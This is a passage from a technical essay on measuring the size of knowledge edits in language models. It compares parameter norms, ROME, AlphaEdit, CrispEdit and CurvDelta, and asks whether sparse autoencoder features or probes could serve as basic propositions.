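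## Measuring change by distance between parameters

We can measure the size of an edit by subtracting the model's old list of parameters from the new one and taking the length of the difference. Unlike comparing output probabilities, this doesn't require a set of prompts. But many different lists of parameters produce exactly the same outputs, and the distance depends on which of them the model has. We can remove most of this dependence by weighting each parameter change by its effect on the outputs, but measuring that effect again requires a reference set of prompts.

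### Limiting the size of the change

An early proposal comes from Zhu and colleagues, in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020). They train the model on the new facts while keeping the parameters within a distance δ of their old values:

minimize the loss on the new facts, subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ.

Here θ₀ and θ are the old and new parameters, and ‖·‖ is a norm, which measures the length of a list of numbers. FT-L, which did best on CounterFact+, is a version of this method. If δ is very small, the model keeps its old facts but doesn't learn the new ones.

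The proposal allows "any suitable norm", and Meng and colleagues use the one that measures only the largest change to any single parameter. The choice of norm can affect which edit is smallest. Suppose a unit outputs 2a + b, where a and b are weights, and we want to raise the output by 1. Each of the three changes below is the smallest under a different common norm.

| Change to a, b | Largest single change | Sum of changes | Ordinary (Euclidean) length |
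|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Which parameters may change also matters. Zhu and colleagues note that with a well-chosen δ for each, training one layer can reach functions that training the whole model can't. What counts as a small distance also depends on the number of edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, replaces the fixed limit with a penalty in one of its comparison methods. The best penalty strength depended strongly on the number of edits, because more edits require larger changes.

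### The smallest change to one layer

ROME uses a norm that depends on what else the edited layer stores. A linear layer multiplies its input vector k by a matrix of weights. For simplicity, suppose the layer has a single output, so the matrix is one row. To add a number r to the output for one particular k, we need to change the weights by a row d with d·k = r.

To find the shortest such d, split it into a part along k and a part at right angles to k. The part at right angles adds nothing to d·k but makes d longer, so the shortest d doesn't have one. This gives

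d = r k / (k·k).

With several outputs, the same formula applies to each row of the change D separately.

This treats all weights alike, although some of them matter more than others for the layer's other inputs. Let k₁, …, k_N be stored inputs whose outputs we want to preserve. Changing the weights by d changes the output for kᵢ by d·kᵢ, and the sum of the squares of these changes is

Σ (d·kᵢ)² = d C dᵀ, where C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ.

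C is the second-moment matrix of the stored inputs. To minimize the sum, we can choose coordinates in which it becomes an ordinary squared length. Let e = d C^(1/2) and k′ = C^(−1/2) k. Then e·k′ = r and the sum is e·e, so the shortest e is r k′ / (k′·k′). Converting back gives

d = r C⁻¹k / (k·C⁻¹k).

Suppose a layer's input has two coordinates, one for football and one for politics. We edit a fact about a footballer who became a politician, so k = (1, 1), and we want to raise the output by 1. Of the five stored inputs, four concern only football, (1, 0), and one concerns only politics, (0, 1). C is then the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1.

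| Measure | Smallest change | Squared length | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain norm | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Weighted by C | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Each edit is smallest by its own measure. The weighted edit changes the politics weight more because fewer stored inputs depend on it. With four inputs about politics and one about football, the weighted edit would be (0.8, 0.2). The plain norm gives the same result as a text that covers both topics equally, so it isn't neutral between the two.

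### ROME and AlphaEdit

Meng and colleagues treat a layer's weight matrix as a memory that maps keys, which identify subjects, to values, which hold facts about them. To find the right layers, they ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored internal states one at a time. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring a feed-forward layer's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The most important feed-forward layers were in the middle of the network.

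ROME edits one of these layers in three steps:

1. It computes the key k by averaging the layer's input at the end of the subject's name over 50 short random texts that precede the name.
2. It searches for a value v that makes the new answer likely when the layer outputs it. A penalty on the KL divergence after a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is a" discourages other changes to what the model knows about the subject.
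3. It sets r to the difference between v and the layer's old output for k, and applies the weighted formula, with C estimated from Wikipedia text.

The result is the smallest change by the weighted measure only for the chosen layer and v. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact equally well, and a different v might produce the same answer with a smaller change to the weights.

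AlphaEdit is stricter about stored inputs. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as allowing only changes that leave the layer's output unchanged for every stored input, so that d·kᵢ = 0 for all i. In the football example, no edit satisfies this because the stored inputs cover both directions. In practice, AlphaEdit sets a threshold and ignores directions in which the stored inputs are weak. If it ignores the politics direction, the edit is (0, 1), with a squared length of 1 and a weighted cost of 1. This edit is not the smallest by either measure in the table, but it changes the output for only one of the five stored inputs, while the other two edits change it for all of them.

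### The same function with different weights

The plain norm has a more basic problem, which became prominent in a debate about why neural networks work well on new data. One hypothesis is that training works best when it ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that one can make such a region arbitrarily sharp by rewriting the network without changing the function it computes.

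In the network w₂·relu(w₁·x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output the same. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore give the same function. Doubling the output by changing only w₂ requires a change of 1 from the first pair and 0.1 from the second, though both pairs give the same function before the edit and after it. A limit of δ = 0.5 would forbid the edit for the first pair and allow it for the second. If w₁ may change as well, the shortest distances that double the output are 0.59 and 0.10.

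We can rescale Llama models in a similar way, although they don't use relu. Their feed-forward layers have an "up-projection" matrix and a "down-projection" matrix. The network multiplies the output of the up-projection by a separate gating signal and passes the result to the down-projection. If we multiply the up-projection by 10 and divide the down-projection by 10, the model's behaviour stays the same, but an edit to the down-projection that has the same effect as before is a tenth of its former plain size.

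Rescaling can also reverse which of two edits is smaller. Suppose a model computes its answer about Ben's citizenship from one pair of weights and its answer about whether he and Ana are compatriots from another. Both pairs are (1, 1), and changing either answer means changing the second weight in its pair by 1, so the two edits are the same size. If we rescale one pair to (10, 0.1), changing its answer becomes the smaller edit, so which edit is smaller depends on which pair we rescale.

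Measuring each change as a proportion of the weights avoids this problem for these two networks, since doubling w₂ is a 100% change in both. But *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that there are ways other than rescaling to rewrite a network without changing its function. Suppose two units have identical inputs and the network adds their outputs with weights (1, 1). The weights (3, −1) give the same sum. In both cases, the smallest change that doubles the sum is to add 1 to each weight. The size of that change is 100% of the length of (1, 1) but only 45% of the length of (3, −1).

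Parameter distance is a well-defined way to compare edits that all start from the same weights, with no rescaling in between. It might also predict how much the model loses. But the scale of each unit's weights depends partly on chance in training, so the plain norm counts changes to some units more than others for no good reason.

ROME's weighted measure is better in that the cost stays the same if we multiply a layer's inputs by 10 and divide its weights by 10, since C grows by a factor of 100 and d shrinks by a factor of 10. But the cost changes if we rescale the layer's outputs and let later layers undo the rescaling, because it measures an edit's effect on the layer and not on the model's answers.

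### Miller's argument about numerical quantities

David Miller, whose redefinition of the weather reverses Dalal's distances, made a similar argument about numbers in 1975. Fitelson's *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism* (2011) presents it with two hypotheses about a pair of quantities, such as the velocities u and v of two objects. From these we can define two more quantities, s = v − 2u and t = 2v − 3u.

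| | u | v | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Truth | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

Hypothesis 2 is closer to the truth about u and exactly right about v, while Hypothesis 1 is closer about s and exactly right about t. As with the weather, the definitions work equally well in the other direction, since u = t − 2s and v = 2t − 3s. If the last row is a model's old weights and the other two rows are edited versions, which edit is closer to the old weights depends on which pair of numbers we use as weights.

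Fitelson observes that such a reversal depends on the assumption that someone who commits to values for one pair of quantities also commits to the corresponding values for the other pair. This assumption is plausible for assertions but may fail for guesses. For a network, it always holds if we convert the computation along with the weights, because the converted network produces the same outputs as the original.

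In Miller's example, the hypotheses are about the velocities themselves, so to choose between the two descriptions we would have to argue that one pair of quantities is more fundamental. We don't have to make that choice for a network, because its weights matter only for what they compute. The outputs are the same however we write the weights, so we can use the outputs to measure the change.

### Measuring weights by their effect on outputs

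Let z be the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token, and let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each score changes with each parameter. A small change Δ to the parameters moves the scores by about JΔ. The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities has its minimum at Δ = 0, so its expansion around that point has no linear term. It begins with a quadratic one:

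D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ (JΔ)ᵀ H (JΔ) = ½ ΔᵀGΔ.

H depends only on the old probabilities, and G, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the average of JᵀHJ over the reference set. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *CurvDelta* that in this setting G equals the Fisher information matrix, which statisticians use to measure how strongly a distribution depends on its parameters.

The resulting length doesn't depend on how we parameterize the model. Suppose a small change Δ′ in new parameters corresponds to Δ = AΔ′ in the old ones. The new matrix of rates is J′ = JA, so J′Δ′ = JAΔ′ = JΔ. The scores move by the same amount and H is the same, so the length is the same too. In the example with relu, changing w₂ by Δw₂ moves the output for x = 1 by w₁·Δw₂, which is 1 × 1 = 1 in one network and 10 × 0.1 = 1 in the other.

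For small changes, this also avoids having to choose between measuring the divergence from old to new and from new to old, because both have the same quadratic term.

### CrispEdit

CrispEdit (Ikram and colleagues, February 2026) minimizes the loss on the edited facts while constraining the loss on a reference set to stay nearly constant. The simplest way to approximate this constraint uses the second derivatives of the reference loss, but it assumes that training has brought that loss to a minimum, which is rarely true of language models. CrispEdit therefore uses a Bregman divergence, which is the change in loss minus the part that is linear in the model's outputs. For the usual training loss, this equals the KL divergence from the old output distribution to the new one, so it compares the edited model with the original, not with the right answers.

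G would have far too many entries to store for a model with billions of parameters. CrispEdit approximates it separately for each layer, using a technique called K-FAC. If D is the change to a layer's weight matrix, its cost is approximately proportional to

trace(S D A Dᵀ),

where A is the average of kkᵀ over the layer's inputs and S is a similar average that reflects how strongly each of the layer's outputs affects the model's predictions. A is ROME's matrix C up to a constant factor. Replacing S with the identity matrix gives ROME's weighted measure, so S is what extends the measure from the layer's outputs to the model's.

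CrispEdit sorts the directions in parameter space by curvature, meaning how much the loss on the model's existing capabilities rises per unit of squared length. It discards the directions with the highest curvature until they account for a share γ of the total curvature. It then trains on the edits, removing the component along the discarded directions from each gradient. It doesn't look for the change that raises the capability loss least.

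Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's constraint is at least as restrictive as that of their own method, CrispEdit, when both edit the same layer. If an edit leaves the layer's output unchanged on every reference input, nothing later in the model changes either, so the edit counts as zero change under G. The converse can fail, because some changes in the layer's output may have no effect on later layers. A summary in the paper calls AlphaEdit's set of permitted changes a strict subset of CrispEdit's, but the proof shows only that CrispEdit's set contains AlphaEdit's. The proof also applies only to exact constraints, while both methods use thresholds in practice.

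The main experiments applied 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Wikipedia text as the reference set. The table gives results for ZsRE. The edited model generated its answers freely, with or without an instruction to answer the question, and another language model judged them. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Method | New answer, with instruction | New answer, without | MMLU | GSM8K |
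|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit installed the most edits and left both general scores about where they were. It took about four minutes, compared with more than seven hours for AlphaEdit. But LocFT-BF, which trains only one carefully chosen layer, preserved the same scores without measuring curvature. Its edits worked less often, especially when there were many of them. After 10,000 edits, it gave the new answer 53.5% of the time with the instruction, compared with 77.4% for CrispEdit. Each general test used only 200 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little.

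CrispEdit preserved abilities less completely in a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, the model's score for following instructions fell from 48.3 to 32.8, and its score on a set of science questions fell from 52 to 42.

Ikram and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to the choice of γ, even at 0.5, holds on ZsRE but not on CounterFact, where the GSM8K score was 43.5 with γ = 0.5 and 76.5 with γ = 0.9. Raising γ further to 0.99 left the GSM8K score unchanged but lowered the share of edited facts the model gave correctly from 79.4% to 51.6%.

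### CurvDelta

Xiao and colleagues apply the same kind of measure to teaching a model new skills and removing unwanted knowledge, though not to editing individual facts. They identify a gap in CrispEdit's procedure. CrispEdit removes the forbidden directions from the gradient, but then passes the result to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the step for each parameter separately. The rescaled step can point in a forbidden direction again. CurvDelta instead writes the whole change to a layer as

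ΔW = P_out δ P_in,

where training adjusts δ and the two fixed matrices P_out and P_in remove the high-curvature directions. The change actually applied to the model therefore always stays in the permitted space.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained two models on mathematics, with 256 samples of web text as the reference set. The table shows the average score on two mathematics tests and on three general knowledge tests. Replay mixes the reference text into the training data.

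| Method | Gemma-3-1B, maths | Gemma-3-1B, knowledge | Llama-2-7B, maths | Llama-2-7B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3 | 18.1 | 36.0 | 31.7 |
| Replay | 21.6 | 14.4 | 36.6 | 42.5 |
| CrispEdit | 19.0 | 23.4 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| CurvDelta | 21.2 | 22.9 | 34.7 | 41.8 |

CurvDelta preserved much more knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning in both models, but did slightly worse in mathematics. CrispEdit preserved slightly more knowledge than CurvDelta in Gemma, and replay did better than CurvDelta on both measures in Llama.

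A separate experiment on removing knowledge gives better evidence that curvature itself matters. Xiao and colleagues compared the low-curvature space with random and high-curvature spaces of the same dimension. At the highest learning rate, models trained in the other two spaces lost general ability and still forgot less of the target knowledge than models trained in the low-curvature space. Since the spaces had the same dimension, the benefit doesn't come just from allowing fewer changes.

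### Curvature depends on units

Both methods compare curvatures to choose which directions to discard, so their edits again depend partly on the parameterization. In the football example, the curvature is 4 for the football weight and 1 for the politics weight. A method that keeps only the direction with less curvature makes the edit (0, 1). If we multiply the layer's politics input by 10 and divide the politics weight by 10, the function stays the same but the curvature of that weight becomes 100. The method then keeps the football weight and makes the edit (1, 0). This edit changes the layer's output for the four stored inputs about football but not for the one about politics.

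ROME's formula still gives the same edit after rescaling. Its answer is (0.2, 0.08), which is (0.2, 0.8) in the old units. The total penalty for a change doesn't depend on the units, but the penalty divided by the change's squared length does, unless the penalty is zero.

CurvDelta's guarantee has the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues show that, under their approximations, the divergence on the reference set is at most ½ Σ κ‖ΔW‖². The sum runs over the edited layers, κ is the highest remaining curvature in each layer, and ‖ΔW‖ is the plain norm. Rescaling all of a layer's inputs together leaves the bound unchanged, but rescaling only some of them can change it.

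### Large changes and the reference set

The quadratic formula is an approximation for small changes. In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose we raise the probability of "Rome" from 0.04 while the probabilities of the other tokens stay in the same proportions to one another. The table compares the actual divergences, in nats, with two quadratic estimates, one using the score for "Rome" as the parameter and the other using its probability.

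| New probability of Rome | Estimate from score | Estimate from probability | Actual, old to new | Actual, new to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| 0.85 | 0.46 | 8.54 | 1.66 | 2.32 |

All four numbers are close for the small change, but the estimates for the large one differ by a factor of more than 18, so the choice of parameters matters again. The actual divergences don't depend on that choice, whatever the size of the change, but computing them means running the reference set through the model after every change. CrispEdit and CurvDelta instead measure curvature once and reuse it.

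A large change to the edited answer may also cause large changes on the reference set, although editors hope it won't. Xiao and colleagues found that the actual divergence after training was on a larger scale than the quadratic estimate, although the two rose and fell together. In a small experiment with image classifiers, Ikram and colleagues recalculated the permitted directions whenever the parameters had moved by more than 25%, because the old directions had become inaccurate.

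We still have to choose the reference set, as we did for output probabilities. If nothing in the set depends on whether Ben and Ana are compatriots, giving up c adds nothing to the distance computed with G.

The choice may matter less for general abilities than this suggests. Ikram and colleagues varied the size of CrispEdit's reference set and found that 100 samples from Wikipedia were enough to keep the GSM8K score at 75.0 after 3,000 edits, compared with 50.0 without any restriction on the changes. Using 100,000 samples didn't help further. Wikipedia contains few school mathematics problems, so the benefit evidently extends beyond the kind of text in the sample. But they varied only the amount of text, not its source.

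AlphaEdit changed facts close to the edit less than CrispEdit did, but it changed general knowledge more. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, the unedited Llama model scored 89.4, compared with 69.1 after AlphaEdit and 55.2 after CrispEdit. On MMLU, after the same number of CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit scored 47.4 and CrispEdit 69.3. A sample of ordinary text is unlikely to mention many neighbours of any particular fact, so an editor who wants to protect them has to decide which facts count as neighbours and add them to the reference set.

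## Using the model's internal features as the basic propositions

The measures so far all need someone to supply a list of atoms, questions or reference texts. Perhaps we could get the list from the network instead. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces activations, which are vectors of numbers that later layers use. If these vectors consist of separate parts with separate meanings, we could treat each part as an atom and count how many an edit changes. Philosophers who believe in objectively basic properties leave it to science to find them, and we can at least examine the inside of a trained network.

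### Which coordinates the architecture singles out

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. Because the function acts on each neuron alone, we can't mix neurons without changing what the layer computes. For example, relu turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, apply relu and rotate back, we get (1, −1) instead.

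*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) notes that we can still reorder the neurons and, with relu, rescale them. Neither operation affects whether a given neuron is active, so "this neuron is active" would be a well-defined atom. But these atoms rarely correspond to facts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that researchers initially hoped to use individual neurons as units of analysis. However, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

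The residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output, has no such built-in coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that layers read from it and write to it through matrices. We can therefore rotate the stream, rotate the matrices to compensate, and get the same function with different coordinates.

Trained models nevertheless favour some coordinates. Tim Dettmers had found a few whose values were up to 20 times larger than those of any other, and Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They also calculated kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. It should be 3 if features point in random directions, but it was far above 3 and fell to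 almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

They tested three explanations:

- **Normalization.** The standard step that rescales the stream depends slightly on the coordinates. Replacing it with a version that doesn't left the extreme values in place.
- **Rounding in the forward pass.** Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, so the model doesn't need its preferred coordinates to run accurately.
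- **Rounding during training.** Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers did as well as the original. Their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

Adam is the remaining suspected cause of the preferred coordinates because it treats each parameter separately, though Elhage and colleagues don't claim to have proved this. If they are right, the coordinates are a side effect of how we train models, and a model without them would contain just as much knowledge. They would therefore be poor candidates for the basic propositions underlying the model's knowledge.

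According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), a quantity belongs to the parameterization and not to the model if we can change it by rewriting the network without changing the network's function. Yao, Li and Liu accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model we have, but they require evidence from several training runs before anyone generalizes from it. The objection matters more for editing than for most research, because an editor may care about only one model.

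### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions in the activations instead of relying on their coordinates. It is a small network trained on the activations x of a larger one. It first computes a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Here σ is a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ while limiting the number of active features, either with a penalty or by keeping only the k largest activations.

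*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a later application to Claude 3 Sonnet that used 34 million features, about 100 of them active at a time. One of these features responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge, so the feature affects the output as well as correlating with the input.

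We could measure an edit by running the same prompts through the model before and after it and counting the features that switch on or off. But the count depends on the preference for few active features. Yao and colleagues point out that we can mix the features' directions and adjust their strengths to compensate, without changing the reconstruction. A penalty on each feature's activity rules out all such mixtures except reordering and changes of sign.

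An example from Leask and colleagues shows why this preference may not produce the atoms we want. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates one feature instead of two. The table gives the number of features that switch on or off.

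| Change | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square to blue circle | 2 | 2 |
| Blue square to red circle | 4 | 2 |

With nine features, every change has the same size, twice the drastic distance. The same would happen with a feature for each of Ana and Ben's four worlds. A preference for few active features can therefore lead to a measure that doesn't distinguish keeping y from keeping c.

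### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders, each with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They asked whether any of the resulting feature dictionaries was canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of indivisible parts.

One test of completeness was to move features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller dictionary had missed something. The dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 without a close match in the one with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

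To test whether features were indivisible, they trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split each direction into about four parts on average. The feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, combined parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

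These parts may not be the true atoms. They explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and a dictionary of a different size might divide the Einstein direction differently. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, which for our purposes means choosing the atoms.

### Different random seeds

Even at a fixed dictionary size, the features depend on the random seed used to start training. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds. But Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement with larger dictionaries and TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k most active features. They counted a feature as shared if two separate comparisons matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, both with a cosine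 similarity of at least 0.7.

By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so we can't identify the seed-dependent ones just by looking for features that make no sense.

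Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if a similar one reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Their table includes several ways of keeping features sparse:

| Type of autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
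|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the models and matching rules differ. In this table, the more stable types reconstruct the activations less well. Training for longer reduced the share of unstable TopK features, but about 8% were still unstable.

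It might still be good enough to count changes only in the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing these damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words. But a stable feature is one that the same training procedure keeps finding, and it may not be basic. If the procedure favours a single feature for "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square", it may do so with every seed.

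The unstable features rarely reappear individually from run to run, but together they span much the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Different runs found roughly the same plane but often used different directions within it as features. This is the familiar problem of choosing between equivalent bases, and it arises here even though the data have true features.

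All the dictionaries in each comparison describe the same model, with the same weights, so the objection that an editor cares about only one model doesn't apply to these results.

### Directions and the angles between them

Instead of using a dictionary, we might ask which propositions the activations represent as directions. Researchers test for this with a linear probe, which predicts whether a proposition is true from a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose Ana and Ben's four worlds correspond to the corners of a square. One straight line separates the worlds where Ana is Portuguese (x) from the rest, and another does the same for Ben (y). The worlds where they are compatriots (c) are at opposite corners, so no line separates them from the other two, and a linear probe would find x and y but not c.

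Rotating or stretching the activations doesn't affect this result. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, if a linear property holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same output distribution. But activations have thousands of dimensions, so those for the four worlds may not lie in a plane. If they form a tetrahedron, probes can find x, y and c equally well.

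A probe for Ana's citizenship doesn't determine what else should change when her citizenship is edited. Let a be 0 if Ana is Portuguese and 1 if she is Brazilian, and let b do the same for Ben. Starting from (0, 0), a move to (1, 0) keeps Ben Portuguese, while a move to (1, 1) makes him Brazilian too, so he and Ana remain compatriots. The probe reads only a, so it gives the same result for both moves. The first move is shorter in these coordinates, but the second is shorter if the model stores a and b − a instead.

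To choose between the moves, we need an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The model's outputs don't determine one. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying a vector for the text so far by a vector for the token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we can apply any invertible matrix to the token vectors and make a compensating change to the text vectors without changing any probability.

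Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose an inner product that makes concepts orthogonal when they can vary independently. They estimate it from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors. That principle alone doesn't determine a basis for Ana and Ben, because x and c can vary as independently as x and y.

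The covariance could settle it, however. Suppose we apply the same idea to a and b, using their covariance over a collection of texts. The shortest change that raises a by 1 then changes b by

Cov(a, b) / Var(a).

This is 0 if the two citizenships are uncorrelated in those texts, and close to 1 if they nearly always agree. The result is the same whether we describe the activations by a and b or by a and b − a, but it depends on the texts, so we now have to choose a reference set instead of a basis.

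It is also unclear how much the angles reveal about a model. Park and others reported orthogonality results in a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, where even random directions are usually almost at right angles.

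### From concepts to propositions

Most of these methods find concepts, while an edit concerns propositions. Chalmers stresses this difference, noting that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, we can't tell who is a citizen of which country just from active features for Ana, Ben, Portugal and Brazil.

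Chalmers proposes a research programme of "thought logging", which would record a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes to propositions over time, and cites work by Feng and colleagues (2024) as a step towards it. They train one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match names to countries. Together, the probes produce propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). A similar method might recover "Ben is a citizen of Portugal", but someone has to decide whether to train a probe for "compatriot of" as well.

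A complete log wouldn't settle which propositions are basic either. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so we may have to limit the log to the most significant propositions. An edit also changes what Chalmers calls dispositional beliefs, which a network stores in its weights. Features and probes detect only what a prompt has made active, so we still need a set of prompts.

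Theories of what an internal state represents generally appeal to the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. Information can't distinguish the bases, since activations that carry information about x and y also carry information about c. But the system might use x and y to work out c and never do the reverse.

### Which facts the model computes from others

Under this proposal, a proposition is basic if the model computes others from it. We could test this by changing how the model represents one fact and checking the model's answers about the others. The table shows three possible results for Ana and Ben.

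| How the model works | Changing x also changes | Changing y also changes | Changing c also changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes c from x and y | c | c | nothing | x, y |
| Computes y from x and c | y | nothing | y | x, c |
| Stores all three separately | nothing | nothing | nothing | x, y, c |

The three propositions are logically symmetrical, but their roles in a computation need not be. Rotating the activations doesn't change the order in which a model computes them, provided we rotate the intervention too. Two models could still give the same answers but compute the propositions in different orders. The smallest edit would then differ between them, as it did between Abe and Bob.

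An experiment with the board game Othello is evidence for such an order. According to Chalmers, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the game and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the representation of a square from a black tile to a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The network evidently computes its moves from the squares, which is a reason to treat the squares as basic.

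But the experiment doesn't determine whether we should describe a square's tile as black or as belonging to the player whose turn it is. Either description defines the other once we know whose turn it is, and changing the tile's colour changes whether each is true.

For facts about the world, Chalmers discusses Meng and colleagues' edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so it seems to derive travel advice from the tower's location. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so it apparently doesn't compute this completion from the edited fact. It may store the link from the tower to the city separately from the link from the city to the tower, although both express the same fact. Chalmers also mentions that such models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

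Chained questions provide weaker evidence about the order of computation. GPT-J recalled nearly all the edited facts but failed most of the questions that depended on them. It may store the answers separately, or compute them from a copy of the fact that the edit didn't reach. We can't tell which from its answers alone, so we would have to intervene on the intermediate fact while the model processes the question.

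If a model does store x, y and c separately, the smallest edit changes only x and leaves the model with a contradiction. If we require consistency, the edit must also give up either y or c. These two options are equally small changes, as they were on a benchmark listing all three facts, and computational order gives no reason to prefer one.

The intervention test also has to cover more than one kind of prompt. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so changing c in a late layer can't affect x in an earlier one, even if the model sometimes infers x from c. We would also need prompts that state that Ana and Ben are compatriots, give Ben's citizenship and ask for Ana's. A model might compute c from x and y for one prompt and x from y and c for another, so there may be no single order.

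Even a consistent order would show only how the model reaches its answers, not which facts are evidence for which. Suppose Ana and Ben play for the same national team, and the model learned each player's citizenship from a separate article. When asked whether they are compatriots, it looks up both citizenships and compares them. The intervention test would therefore favour x and y as atoms, and the smallest edit to Ana's citizenship would leave Ben Portuguese. That result is wrong because players on the same national team share a citizenship.

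## The same edited models ranked by different measures

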